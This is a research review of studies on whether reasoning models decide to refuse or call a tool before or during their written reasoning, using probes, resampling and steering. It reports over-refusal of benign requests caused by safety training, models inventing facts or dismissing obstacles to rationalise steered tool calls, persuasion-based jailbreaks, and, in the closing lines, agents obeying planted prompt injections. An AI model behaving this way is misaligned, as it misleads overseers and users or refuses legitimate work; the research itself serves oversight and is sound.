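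Those reversals did not make the models better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. GPT-OSS-20B's training in deliberative alignment might explain the difference, since a model that has learned to search its policies may find more reasons to refuse, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

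A majority label can miss smaller changes, such as a fall from 30 of 32 refusals to 18 of 32, so Ri and colleagues also counted any movement in the right direction and measured its average size. Phi-4-Reasoning looked somewhat better on these measures, but the general result held. Behaviour also hardly changed when they made the models reason for longer by blocking the marker that ends the reasoning.

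### When the reasoning changes its mind

Much of this reasoning looks like deliberation. A model may write that a request could help someone build a weapon, then that the user is probably a novelist, then that the details are too specific for a novel. Ri and colleagues tested whether these shifts affect the response. They compared two points in the same chain, so the result does not depend on outcomes merely being consistent at each point.

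The researchers had each model write four chains of thought for each of 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts. Three other language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral, and each sentence received the majority label. For each change of stance, defined as a switch from one leaning to the other, the researchers cut the reasoning before and after the switch, sampled 100 final responses from both cuts, and compared the refusal rates.

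Suppose the novelist sentence moves the text from refusal towards compliance. If 98 of the 100 responses are refusals before it and 97 are refusals after it, Ri and colleagues call the change performative, because the tone shifts but the model's behaviour barely changes. If refusals fall from 98 to 40, they call the change meaningful.

Only 15–34% of the chains contained any change of stance, and 71–92% of those changes had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. Around three quarters of all changes came when the outcome was already locked, meaning that at least 95% of the responses sampled just before the change agreed with each other. Of the changes that did have an effect, 87–98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

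The share of stance changes without effect may be somewhat too high. With 100 responses on each side, a rise from 50 refusals to 60 would not pass a conventional significance test, so the method misses modest effects. Labelling errors can also add changes of stance that never happened, and these would have no effect on the outcome. When Ri and colleagues checked a sample, the three labelling models all agreed on 64.4% of sentences. Neither problem seems large enough to overturn the result, because so many changes came after the outcome was locked.

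But the test covers only reversals. Most chains of thought have none, and a model can reason steadily toward a refusal without arguing the other side. Earlier sentences can also lock in the outcome. Many of the visible reversals have no influence on the response, but other parts of the chain may still have some.

### What safety methods do to the reasoning

Several research groups have tried to make reasoning models safer by changing their reasoning. Ri and colleagues tested nine of these methods, three of which intervene while the model runs. SafePath, in the version tested, begins the reasoning with the sentence "Let's think about safety first." PSR pauses generation every 32 tokens, prompts the model to judge whether its text is harmful, and discards the latest piece if the model answers yes. SafeRemind inserts a reminder about harmful content when the model's uncertainty over the next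 token suddenly drops, which its developers take as a sign that the model is about to commit to a decision.

The other six methods retrain the model. STAR-1 uses 1,000 examples of reasoning from safety policies, R1-ACT uses examples with an explicit assessment of harm, and SafeKey adds training aimed at the key sentence where the reasoning turns towards safety. STAIR and RAPO use rewards or preferences to train for better safety reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusal so that it writes its own safety reasoning, then trains it on the results. The paper reports that this made DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 models significantly safer and preserved their reasoning ability.

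The results for Qwen3-8B show what these methods cost on benign requests:

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| PSR | 86.9% | 6.1% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% | 11.0% |
| SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% |

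ThinkSafe made Qwen3-8B much less likely to answer a harmful request, but the model then refused almost half of the benign ones. No method reduced both harmful answers and refusals of benign requests on any of the four models.

On Qwen3-8B, RAPO led to less harmful compliance and less over-refusal than STAR-1, STAIR or R1-ACT. A developer who worries far more about harmful answers than needless refusals might reasonably accept the additional refusals it causes. The same method can affect another model very differently. RAPO made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. STAR-1, although meant to make the model safer, raised its harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7% while cutting its over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8%.

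Meaningful changes of stance mostly became rarer with the three methods that add text, whereas they should have become more common if the methods worked by prompting real deliberation. With SafePath, the average number of changes per chain fell from 0.19 to 0.03 in Olmo-3-7B-Think, from 0.14 to 0.05 in Phi-4-Reasoning, from 0.10 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.09 to 0.05 in GPT-OSS-20B. The added sentence seems to tilt the reasoning towards caution from the start, and the model then continues in that direction.

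The effect of retraining depended on the source of the training text. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train a model on its own reasoning, left the first-token signal about as readable as before and reduced both kinds of stance change. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use reasoning from other sources, lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average. They also reduced the total number of stance changes but largely preserved the meaningful ones. STAR-1's effect on GPT-OSS-20B shows that a weaker early signal did not make a model safer.

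Fewer changes of stance are a loss only if one wants the model to deliberate. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) instead trains models to make the safety decision before they reason. It reports high refusal of harmful requests with relatively low over-refusal, and a better balance between the two than two other defences, SafeChain and R2D, on every model tested. It also reports that over-refusal remains noticeable in some settings. An early decision may therefore still be a good one, even if the written reasoning then plays a smaller role.

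### Which models and which requests

Ri and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only open-weight models of moderate size. The dip in the middle of the reasoning also appeared in five other models, the largest being Qwen3-32B. They argue against assuming that scale will fix the problem, since other studies have found larger models unreliable on safety too, but they have no direct evidence about much larger reasoning models. They also measured only refusal and compliance, and did not cover deception, privacy, factual accuracy or multi-turn conversations.

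It is also unclear where in training the early signal arises. It appears both in models that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output and in Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which had extra reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That kind of training therefore does not seem to shift the decision into the written reasoning.

The hardest limit to assess is how many of the prompts were too clear-cut to need any thought. They are deliberately misleading, which should make them harder than the fentanyl request. But if a disguise works immediately, the model may treat the request as ordinary and answer it without reconsidering.

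*When Does Chain of Thought Improve Safety* (2026) gives some support to this reading. When the chain of thought assessed the request but treated the decision as straightforward, the models handled 97% of benign requests correctly but only 61% of harmful ones.

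## Resampling shows that refusal also depends on the reasoning

Ri and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model would refuse each of thousands of prompts, with one completion per prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead gave each model the same prompt many times. Processing a prompt involves no random sampling, so the hidden state just before the reasoning is practically the same on every run. If that state fixes the outcome, the model should always refuse a given request or always answer it, whatever reasoning it writes. Any variation in the outcome must come from the tokens the model sampled afterwards.

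### Five chains, with five responses to each

The main dataset contains 1,946 prompts from five public collections, ranging from plainly harmful requests to borderline ones. GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of them that Yamaguchi and colleagues added 500 borderline prompts for this experiment. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five final responses from each chain, for up to 25 responses per prompt.

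They tested four models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned to reason through distillation, by imitating about 800,000 outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B also learned its reasoning from a larger model. GPT-OSS-20B is the only one trained directly with reinforcement learning, and the only one trained with deliberative alignment.

A language model graded each response without seeing the reasoning. Refusals scored 0. Every other response received the average of two ratings between 0 and 1, one for how specific it was and one for how convincing.

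Yamaguchi and colleagues then compare two standard deviations of the response scores. The first, the spread given the prompt, is calculated over all of a prompt's responses. The second, the spread given the chain, is calculated over the five responses that follow each chain, then averaged over the prompt's chains. In their example, a prompt has two chains, and every response scores 0 after one chain and 1 after the other. The spread given the prompt is then 0.5, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1, while the spread given the chain is 0.

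| Model | Average score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain of thought roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models, and reduced it by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by over 90% in GPT-OSS-20B. So once GPT-OSS-20B has written its reasoning, whether it will refuse is almost certain.

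Small samples can exaggerate this effect. If 24 of a prompt's 25 responses are refusals and one complies by chance, the spread over all 25 is about 0.20. But four of the five groups contain only refusals, so the average spread within groups is only 0.08, even though the chains made no difference. Rare exceptions like this could explain a good part of the fall in the first three models, but not the much steeper fall in GPT-OSS-20B.

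Individual prompts give better evidence. Every model had some prompts where the spread fell from nearly 0.5 to nearly 0, as in the two-chain example. If a model refused such a prompt half the time regardless of its reasoning, the chance of all five groups each being unanimous would be about one in a million.

These prompts may be a small minority, especially for GPT-OSS-20B. A spread can't exceed 0.5, so that model's average of 0.045 implies that its scores varied on at least 9% of prompts, compared with at least 42% for the DeepSeek model based on Llama. Some of that variation may reflect how detailed the answers were rather than whether the model refused. A low spread on the remaining prompts does not prove that GPT-OSS-20B made its decision before it began to reason, and Yamaguchi and colleagues warn against this inference in a footnote.

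### Where the outcome settles

To find out where in the reasoning the outcome settles, Yamaguchi and colleagues picked prompts whose outcomes had a spread of at least 0.43 given the prompt and at most 0.03 given the chain. With five complete chains for each prompt, this essentially means that two chains led to one outcome and three to the other. For example, when asked for a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy, GPT-OSS-20B complied after two of its chains and refused after three.

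They drew 32 of these prompts at random for each of two models, GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model based on Llama. Starting with the prompt alone, they added the chain's sentences one at a time. At each step, the model wrote the rest of its reasoning and a final response ten times. In the truncation tests on multiple-choice questions, the model instead had to answer as soon as its reasoning stopped.

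In the DeepSeek model, the spread dropped sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually over the whole chain. The individual chains that Yamaguchi and colleagues display also shift gradually, which suggests that the gradual decline is not just an effect of averaging over 32 prompts whose outcomes each settled abruptly at a different sentence.

To study the opening sentences of the DeepSeek model's chains, they had the model continue from each one 15 times. Openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. For one request, the model refused on all 15 runs after one opening and complied almost fully after another, with an average score of 0.98. Some openings left the outcome close to even.

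The same openings had broadly similar effects on the other DeepSeek model. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have picked up the same associations between openings and outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test this on DeepSeek-R1 or try the second model's openings on the first.

For these prompts, the written reasoning affects the outcome but shows little sign of deliberation. The model randomly samples one of several nearly interchangeable openings, which largely determines whether it refuses before it has weighed anything in writing. The rest of the chain may be post-hoc reasoning for a decision made in the first sentence, even though the prompt had not settled whether the model would refuse.

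The gradual change in GPT-OSS-20B looks more like the model deciding as it reasons. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its full function. If so, results from small distilled models, which safety researchers use heavily, may not apply to models trained differently. But the two models also differ in size and safety training, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

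### How refusal can be both predictable and open

Ri and colleagues describe the decision as already strongly encoded when the reasoning begins, while Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that models do not make refusal decisions solely before the reasoning. The measurements behind these two claims are compatible, even though the claims sound incompatible.

A probe that reads the state before any reasoning gives every run of the same prompt the same score. If the model refuses on three runs out of five, the probe can't identify which three, even if its AUROC is high. Ri and colleagues read the state one token later, but that token is usually a poor predictor of the outcome.

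In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, the model always refuses 40, always answers another 40, and refuses the remaining 20 half the time. Researchers run each prompt once and use a probe that ranks the three groups correctly but cannot distinguish prompts within a group. Its AUROC is 0.98, even though a fifth of the prompts are equally likely to be refused or answered. If 40 prompts are that uncertain, 30 are always refused and 30 are always answered, the AUROC is still 0.92.

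In the case with 20 open prompts, the average spread given the prompt would be 0.10. Qwen3-8B, one of two models that both studies tested, had a spread of 0.105 in Yamaguchi's experiment, and Ri and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.971 on that model. The studies used different prompts, so the close match is partly luck, but both results could easily be true of the same model.

Timing also explains some of the apparent conflict. Ri and colleagues don't check consistency until 20% of the way through the reasoning. If a model's opening sentence determines the outcome, that outcome would already look settled by then.

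This account explains the GPT-OSS-20B results less well. Ri and colleagues find the model's outcomes mostly consistent at the 20% mark, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues find that they settle gradually. The most likely reason is that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts where the model's chains had already led to different outcomes. On most prompts, the chains lead to the same outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues also let the model finish its reasoning after each cut, so later sentences could change the outcome.

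Ri and colleagues left out plainly harmful collections such as AdvBench, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues took 520 prompts from it before removing duplicates. The averages reported by Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore include many easy refusals and probably understate how open the outcome is in harder cases, while their 32 selected prompts overstate it.

Which prompts are hard also depends on the model. The DeepSeek model based on Llama complied with a request for instructions on identity theft after two of its five chains and refused after the other three, though few people would call that request borderline.

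Even a perfectly consistent refusal may depend on the written reasoning. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) altered the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B on 17 prompts and reversed most of its decisions, in both directions. The reversed decisions included some refusals of harmful requests that the model had otherwise refused every time. The sample is tiny, and the model did not write the altered reasoning, but the result gives some support to the footnote's warning.

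The most plausible reading of the two studies is that many prompts make one outcome close to certain, and that on the rest the model's written reasoning, sometimes just its first sentence, determines the outcome. Neither study measures how common prompts of the second kind are in ordinary use.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The early signal might also represent the danger of the request or the user's intent, rather than a decision about whether to refuse. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may be a worried parent or a would-be poisoner. A model could represent the information as dangerous but still answer because it classifies the user's intent as harmless. It could also refuse a harmless question about "killing" a computer process because of the wording. A probe trained on refusals could be detecting the danger, the intent or the decision.

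Earlier research found that a single direction in the hidden states of ordinary chat models largely controls refusal. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the equivalent direction from reasoning models, the models complied with more harmful requests, but the effect was less reliable than in chat models. Removing the direction also typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5–30%, so refusal seems harder to isolate in reasoning models.

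It was also unclear what the direction represents. Researchers had often treated it as a measure of how harmful the model takes a request to be. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using the ordinary chat models Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2. They read the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last token of the whole prompt, after a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The full instruction is available at both points, so a difference between them reflects further computation, not new information.

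They sorted instructions by whether they were harmful and whether the model accepted them. Two groups are cases of correct behaviour, namely refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones, and Zhao and colleagues computed the average hidden state of each. They then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. One of their measures is a difference in cosine similarity,

$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{c}_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{c}_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

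which is positive when a state $\mathbf{h}$ is more like those of refused harmful instructions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

| Type of mistake | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a harmful instruction | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Refused a harmless instruction | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

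At the end of the instruction, the states group by harmfulness, even when the model goes on to respond wrongly. A few tokens later, they group by what the model will do. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, this pattern alone doesn't prove that harmfulness and refusal are separate. The model's representation of harmfulness might have become wrong by the second point.

Zhao and colleagues therefore used steering, with a harmfulness direction taken from the first point and a refusal direction taken from the second. In Llama2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so they could not tell the directions apart by checking for refusals. They instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no.

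In Zhao and colleagues' example of the test, the model answers "No" when asked about someone who wants to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". When asked about a bomb instead, the model normally answers "Certainly", and reversing the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No".

When the refusal direction is added, the model's answer about the bomb changes from "Certainly" to "No", which in this test means that the bomb is harmless. If the direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer would stay "Certainly". The direction instead appears to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever they mean in context. Replying to a reader, Zhao and colleagues accepted that this may be shallower than a decision not to answer.

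Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harmfulness signal alone and tested it on harmful requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safety training. They report that it classified 75% of these requests correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. So in many cases Qwen2 had represented the request as harmful but still complied. The harmfulness signal also barely changed when Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions.

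### The same distinction in reasoning models

Later studies mostly support the separation between harmfulness and refusal. *HARC* (2026) finds a similar structure in five model families. Reblitz-Richardson extends the finding to a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, where the harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from later in the prompt have a cosine similarity of 0.16. But when both directions come from the end of the instruction, their similarity is 0.98, probably because largely the same examples define both. The apparent separation therefore depends heavily on how and where researchers measure it.

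The steering evidence is also weaker than the geometric evidence. In Reblitz-Richardson's version of the harm question, steering along the harmfulness direction reversed a third of a Qwen model's answers. It seemed to work on Llama-3.1-8B too, but the effect disappeared in a stricter test that compared it with a push of the same size in a random direction.

Models also differ in how closely refusal follows harmful intent. In small tests by Reblitz-Richardson, Llama-3.1-8B refused nine of ten requests with harmful intent, while OLMo-3-7B refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests.

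Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, followed both signals through the reasoning of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Probes could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at every point they sampled, though less well in the middle of the reasoning than at either end. For refusal, Weng and colleagues measured how strongly a hidden state favours words of refusal over words of compliance:

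$$R(\mathbf{h}) = \log \frac{\sum_{r} e^{z_r(\mathbf{h})}}{\sum_{c} e^{z_c(\mathbf{h})}}.$$

Here $z_r$ and $z_c$ are the scores that a refusal word $r$ and a compliance word $c$ would get if the model chose its next word from the state $\mathbf{h}$. The model's MLP layers process each token's state separately. Weng and colleagues added up how much more these layers raise this quantity for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

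The total was small at 25, 50 and 75% of the way through the reasoning. It rose to a median of 16.76 across the six models at the start of the final response, compared with 13.94 at the same point with reasoning turned off.

The jump may mark the point where the model needs particular words to refuse, with the decision made much earlier. It could also mean that the models recognise harm early and decide to refuse only at the end, which would contradict Ri and colleagues. The measure can't separate these explanations because it counts only support for those words. A model halfway through its reasoning is not about to write an apology, so the score would be low there even if the decision were final. *First Token Matters* found much the same at the start of the reasoning, where models suppressed words such as "Sorry" even before an eventual refusal.

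The distinction also offers another interpretation of Ri and colleagues' probes. The probes worked even when all the prompts were harmful, so they weren't just telling harmful prompts from benign ones. Disguised requests vary in how harmful they seem to a model, though, and the model probably refuses the ones that seem worse more often. A probe could therefore rank prompts well just by detecting how harmful they seem to the model. The early state would then contain a judgement that influences the decision, but the reasoning could still determine whether the model refuses. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) similarly describes refusal in GPT-OSS-120B as the product of an early harmfulness signal, the written reasoning and a mechanism that controls whether the reasoning overrides the signal.

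To distinguish the two interpretations, researchers would need a set of requests where the model judges all of them equally harmful but refuses only some of them. If a probe could still predict which ones the model refuses, it would be detecting more than harmfulness.

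## Decisions to call a tool

The decision to call a tool is simpler than the decision to refuse a request, which is hard to separate from how harmful the model rates the request. An agent's prompt lists the tools the model may use, such as a calculator or a web search, and the model either writes a structured request to one of them or replies in ordinary text. This choice matters for monitoring because agents send emails, move money and delete files by calling tools.

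### Reading the choice in advance

Esakkiraja and colleagues ask whether a reasoning model chooses to call a tool before it reasons about doing so. Each example in their main benchmark, Nvidia's When2Call, contains a user's request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The model should call a tool in about 57% of the examples. In the rest, it should answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that its tools can't do the job. The researchers built a second benchmark from two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one where a listed tool fits the request and one where none does.

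They ran two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and labelled each example by whether the model called a tool. They then trained probes to predict that label from hidden states at nine points, starting just before the first reasoning token and continuing through the reasoning to the first token after it.

Before any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. The AUROC dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The drop may occur because each probe reads the state of a single token, and a token near the start of the reasoning may mostly carry information about the sentence in progress. The model can still draw on the earlier states, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that it has become less certain.

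The choice that probes read before the reasoning matched the choice they read at its end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the reasoning changed the choice or the early reading was wrong. Esakkiraja and colleagues also probed GPT-OSS-20B. Early prediction was again strong, but the early readings matched the final ones less often. This lower agreement fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the model's refusals settle gradually.

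The early probe could be detecting only whether a tool matches the request, rather than a decision to call it. A model with an empty tool list has nothing to call, and in the BFCL examples the right choice depends entirely on whether there is a match. A probe that detected the match would predict most calls correctly, even if the model had not yet decided anything.

Other studies show that whether a model needs a tool and whether it will call one are separate signals. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, counted a tool as necessary if the model failed a task without it. Probes on the last prompt token predicted necessity with an AUROC of 0.89–0.96 across six models. But Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found that four models called a tool they didn't need, or failed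 to call one they did, on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic questions.

Cheng and colleagues could often use probes on the hidden states to predict both whether a tool was needed and whether the model would call one. In the late layers at the last prompt token, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. The state there evidently contains information about the coming action besides the need for a tool. But these models acted immediately, so the action probe was predicting the next token.

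### Pushing the choice

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the vector from the average early state without a tool call to the average with one, and added it to induce calls or subtracted it to suppress them. For each combination of model, benchmark and direction, they used 100 examples that had played no part in computing the vector. At the highest strength, the following shares of choices flipped:

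| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the overall range as 7–79%. Weaker pushes generally had less effect. On When2Call, for instance, the weakest push made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 16% of cases.

Steering with a control vector of similar size, taken from an unrelated task in which a model judges statements true or false, flipped no choices, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction. If the models sampled their tokens as usual in these runs, this result also suggests that few choices would have changed on an ordinary rerun.

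Because the vector also acts on every token of the reasoning, these results can't isolate the effect of the early state. With reasoning turned off, the strongest steering of Qwen3-4B on When2Call induced calls in 29% of cases and suppressed them in 18%, less than half the rates with reasoning. This suggests that steering during the reasoning matters. Its effects probably build up because each steered sentence becomes part of the text that the model continues from.

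In all eight combinations, the average unsteered chain of thought was longer for examples where steering flipped the decision than for those where it didn't, although in one case the difference was tiny. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B toward calling a tool on When2Call, the average was 420 tokens for decisions that flipped and 158 for those that didn't. If length is a rough sign of difficulty, steering mostly changed decisions that were already close.

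Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, intervened more narrowly. They used pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. The model calls a tool when asked to "write" a function and replies in text when asked to "discuss" it. They computed the average difference between the paired requests' hidden states at the last prompt token, then added it to the hidden state at that token, at one layer.

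Adding the vector in Qwen3-8B produced a tool call on every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" prompts. This was an easy test because the researchers kept only prompt pairs in which the verb already determined whether the model called a tool. In long simulated telecom conversations with many tools, adding the same vector induced a call in 70% of turns, and removing it suppressed 36.7% of calls. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

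This is much cleaner evidence that the state at the end of the prompt can cause the choice. But Gong and colleagues ran the models with thinking turned off, so no reasoning came between the altered state and the action. Their experiment doesn't show whether altering the state at that single point would still affect the action after several hundred tokens of reasoning.

They also found that much of the tendency to call a tool comes from the developer's part of the prompt. With only the instructions on how to format a call, Qwen3-8B's probability of making one was close to 1, whether or not the request needed it. In the full prompt, a request for analysis suppressed this tendency, while a request for action mostly did not. An early signal that the model will call a tool may therefore partly reflect the absence of anything in the request to suppress the call.

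The choice between tools can also be steered. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the difference between two tools' average internal states switched the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of held-out tool pairs, across eight models.

### How the reasoning adapts

In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user tells Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model reasons that changing the volume doesn't play music and replies that it can't play the song. The early probe had given a tool call a probability of 0.16. When steered towards a call, the model again notes that the tool only adjusts volume, but then reasons that the user may want the song played, that the volume tool is the only one it has, and that the correct action is therefore to set the volume to 100.

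Steering the other way produces a different sort of reasoning. When a user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model finds the right tool and fills in the city within five sentences. The steered model's output is nearly three times as long, expresses doubt about whether the tool needs a state as well as a city, and ends with a request for more details.

To see how common such changes were, Esakkiraja and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the steered and unsteered responses to each example at the highest strength. Each judge assigned the change to one of six categories. The counts below add up both models and both benchmarks, and include only cases where the judges agreed:

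| Category | What the steered response does | Switched to a call (161) | Switched to no call (88) | Same choice (353) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated support | Invents facts, values or user intentions | 108 | 4 | 4 |
| Constraint override | Notes an obstacle, then dismisses it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 | 1 |
| Seamless divergence | Argues fluently for a different action | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| Inflated deliberation | Hedges and rechecks much more | 0 | 29 | 104 |
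| Decision instability | Argues for one action, then shifts | 4 | 32 | 2 |
| No meaningful difference | Differs only on the surface | 0 | 0 | 239 |

When steering induced a call, the model nearly always invented support for it or dismissed an obstacle. It dismissed an obstacle in the Baby Shark case. When steering suppressed a call, the model usually hedged, wavered or argued for the other action.

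Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation, meaning that the model constructs reasons for a choice that the steering has imposed. The benchmarks may partly explain the contrast between the two directions, though. In many examples where the model had not called a tool, a call was unjustified because the tools didn't fit or the user had left out a required detail. To justify a call in those cases, the model almost always has to make something up, whereas it can justify not calling a suitable tool just by being more cautious.

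The steering could also have worked through the reasoning. If the vector makes the model more likely to write that the volume tool might work, that sentence may help cause the call. The text would look the same if the model had decided on the call first and then written a justification for it.

The categories are also somewhat hard to tell apart. The judges disagreed on 7–38% of examples, depending on the setting, and in BFCL cases with an induced call they most often disagreed over whether the model had invented support or overridden a constraint. They also labeled three cases as seamless divergence even though the model's choice hadn't changed, and that category requires a different action. These problems hardly affect the main pattern, since inventing support and overriding a constraint both involve bad reasons for a call.

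Many decisions did not change under steering. When asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, the steered Qwen3-4B wrote 3.57 times as much as before, including doubts about whether the tool accepts states as well as cities, but made the same tool call. This is some evidence that a clear request can determine the choice however much the model writes.

### A choice that forms late

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a different choice of action and found nearly the opposite timing. The model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and must decide at a given moment whether to speak. Speaking would be useful if, for example, the group had just accepted a wrong deadline. The conversations are synthetic, and speaking is the right choice at only about 13% of the moments.

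Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the hidden state added little. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25, 50 and 75% of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

To check their method, Mendi and Bent trained a copy of the same model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. A probe on the prompt predicted that copy's choice with an AUROC of 0.997. The probes can therefore find an early choice when there is one, and a model of this size can choose in a single pass, though the original model apparently doesn't do so when it reasons.

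Before it began reasoning, the original model did represent some information about which of five kinds of contribution the conversation called for, such as a correction or a definition. A probe identified the kind with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, compared with 0.20 for chance and about 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, balanced accuracy had fallen to 0.335. The model seems to recognise the kind of situation at once and work out later what to do about it.

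A model has often written down its conclusion by its last reasoning token, so the sharp rise at the end may simply reflect the probe picking up that conclusion. The same is true of the near-perfect final readings for tool calls. Mendi and Bent also sampled no points between 75% and the end, so they can't say whether the choice formed in the closing sentence or some way before it.

The researchers therefore tested whether the text affects the choice. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of matching length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect comes from disrupting the format, which pushes the model towards its behaviour without reasoning, when it speaks at almost every opportunity. The 12.6-point difference is a better estimate of what the first half of the reasoning contributes than either figure alone, and it is modest but statistically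 reliable.

### Why the timing differs

The difference is probably due in part to the task, since reasoning has more left to settle when a model has no clear answer at the start. A model can often tell from the prompt, in one pass, whether a listed tool fits a request. Deciding whether a remark would help a conversation takes judgement, and Qwen3-8B was poor at it. Its reasoning separated the right moments to speak from the wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.637.

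Both studies trained their probes on what the model did, whether or not it was correct, so their labels are more similar than one might expect. But the labeled examples are very different. Esakkiraja and colleagues compared tool calls with every other response, so their "no tool" group mixes requests with no tools, unsuitable tools and missing details. Any of these makes the two groups easier for a probe to tell apart.

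Mendi and Bent removed a similar clue. Many of their speaking moments came from specially written scenarios and many of the silent ones from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the source. When they compared only conversations of the same kind, most of the apparent early signal disappeared.

They also chose the probe's layer without using the test examples, whereas Esakkiraja and colleagues picked the best layer from a sweep. That can inflate a score slightly but could hardly produce an AUROC of 0.95. The lack of a text-only baseline is a bigger problem. The early reading would be weak evidence of a choice if a classifier given only the request and the tool list scored 0.9 on When2Call, but strong evidence if that classifier scored 0.6.

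The late result comes from only one model and 196 examples, and most of the probing used shortened, three-line versions of the conversations. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond the text baseline, so they treat the absence of an early choice as specific to the short versions.

### Agents that act step by step

Two further studies track action choices without relying on probes, and both find that much of the choice forms during the reasoning. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read text, such as an email, in which a third party has planted an instruction. They reran each agent many times from the point where it had read the instruction and recorded whether it obeyed.

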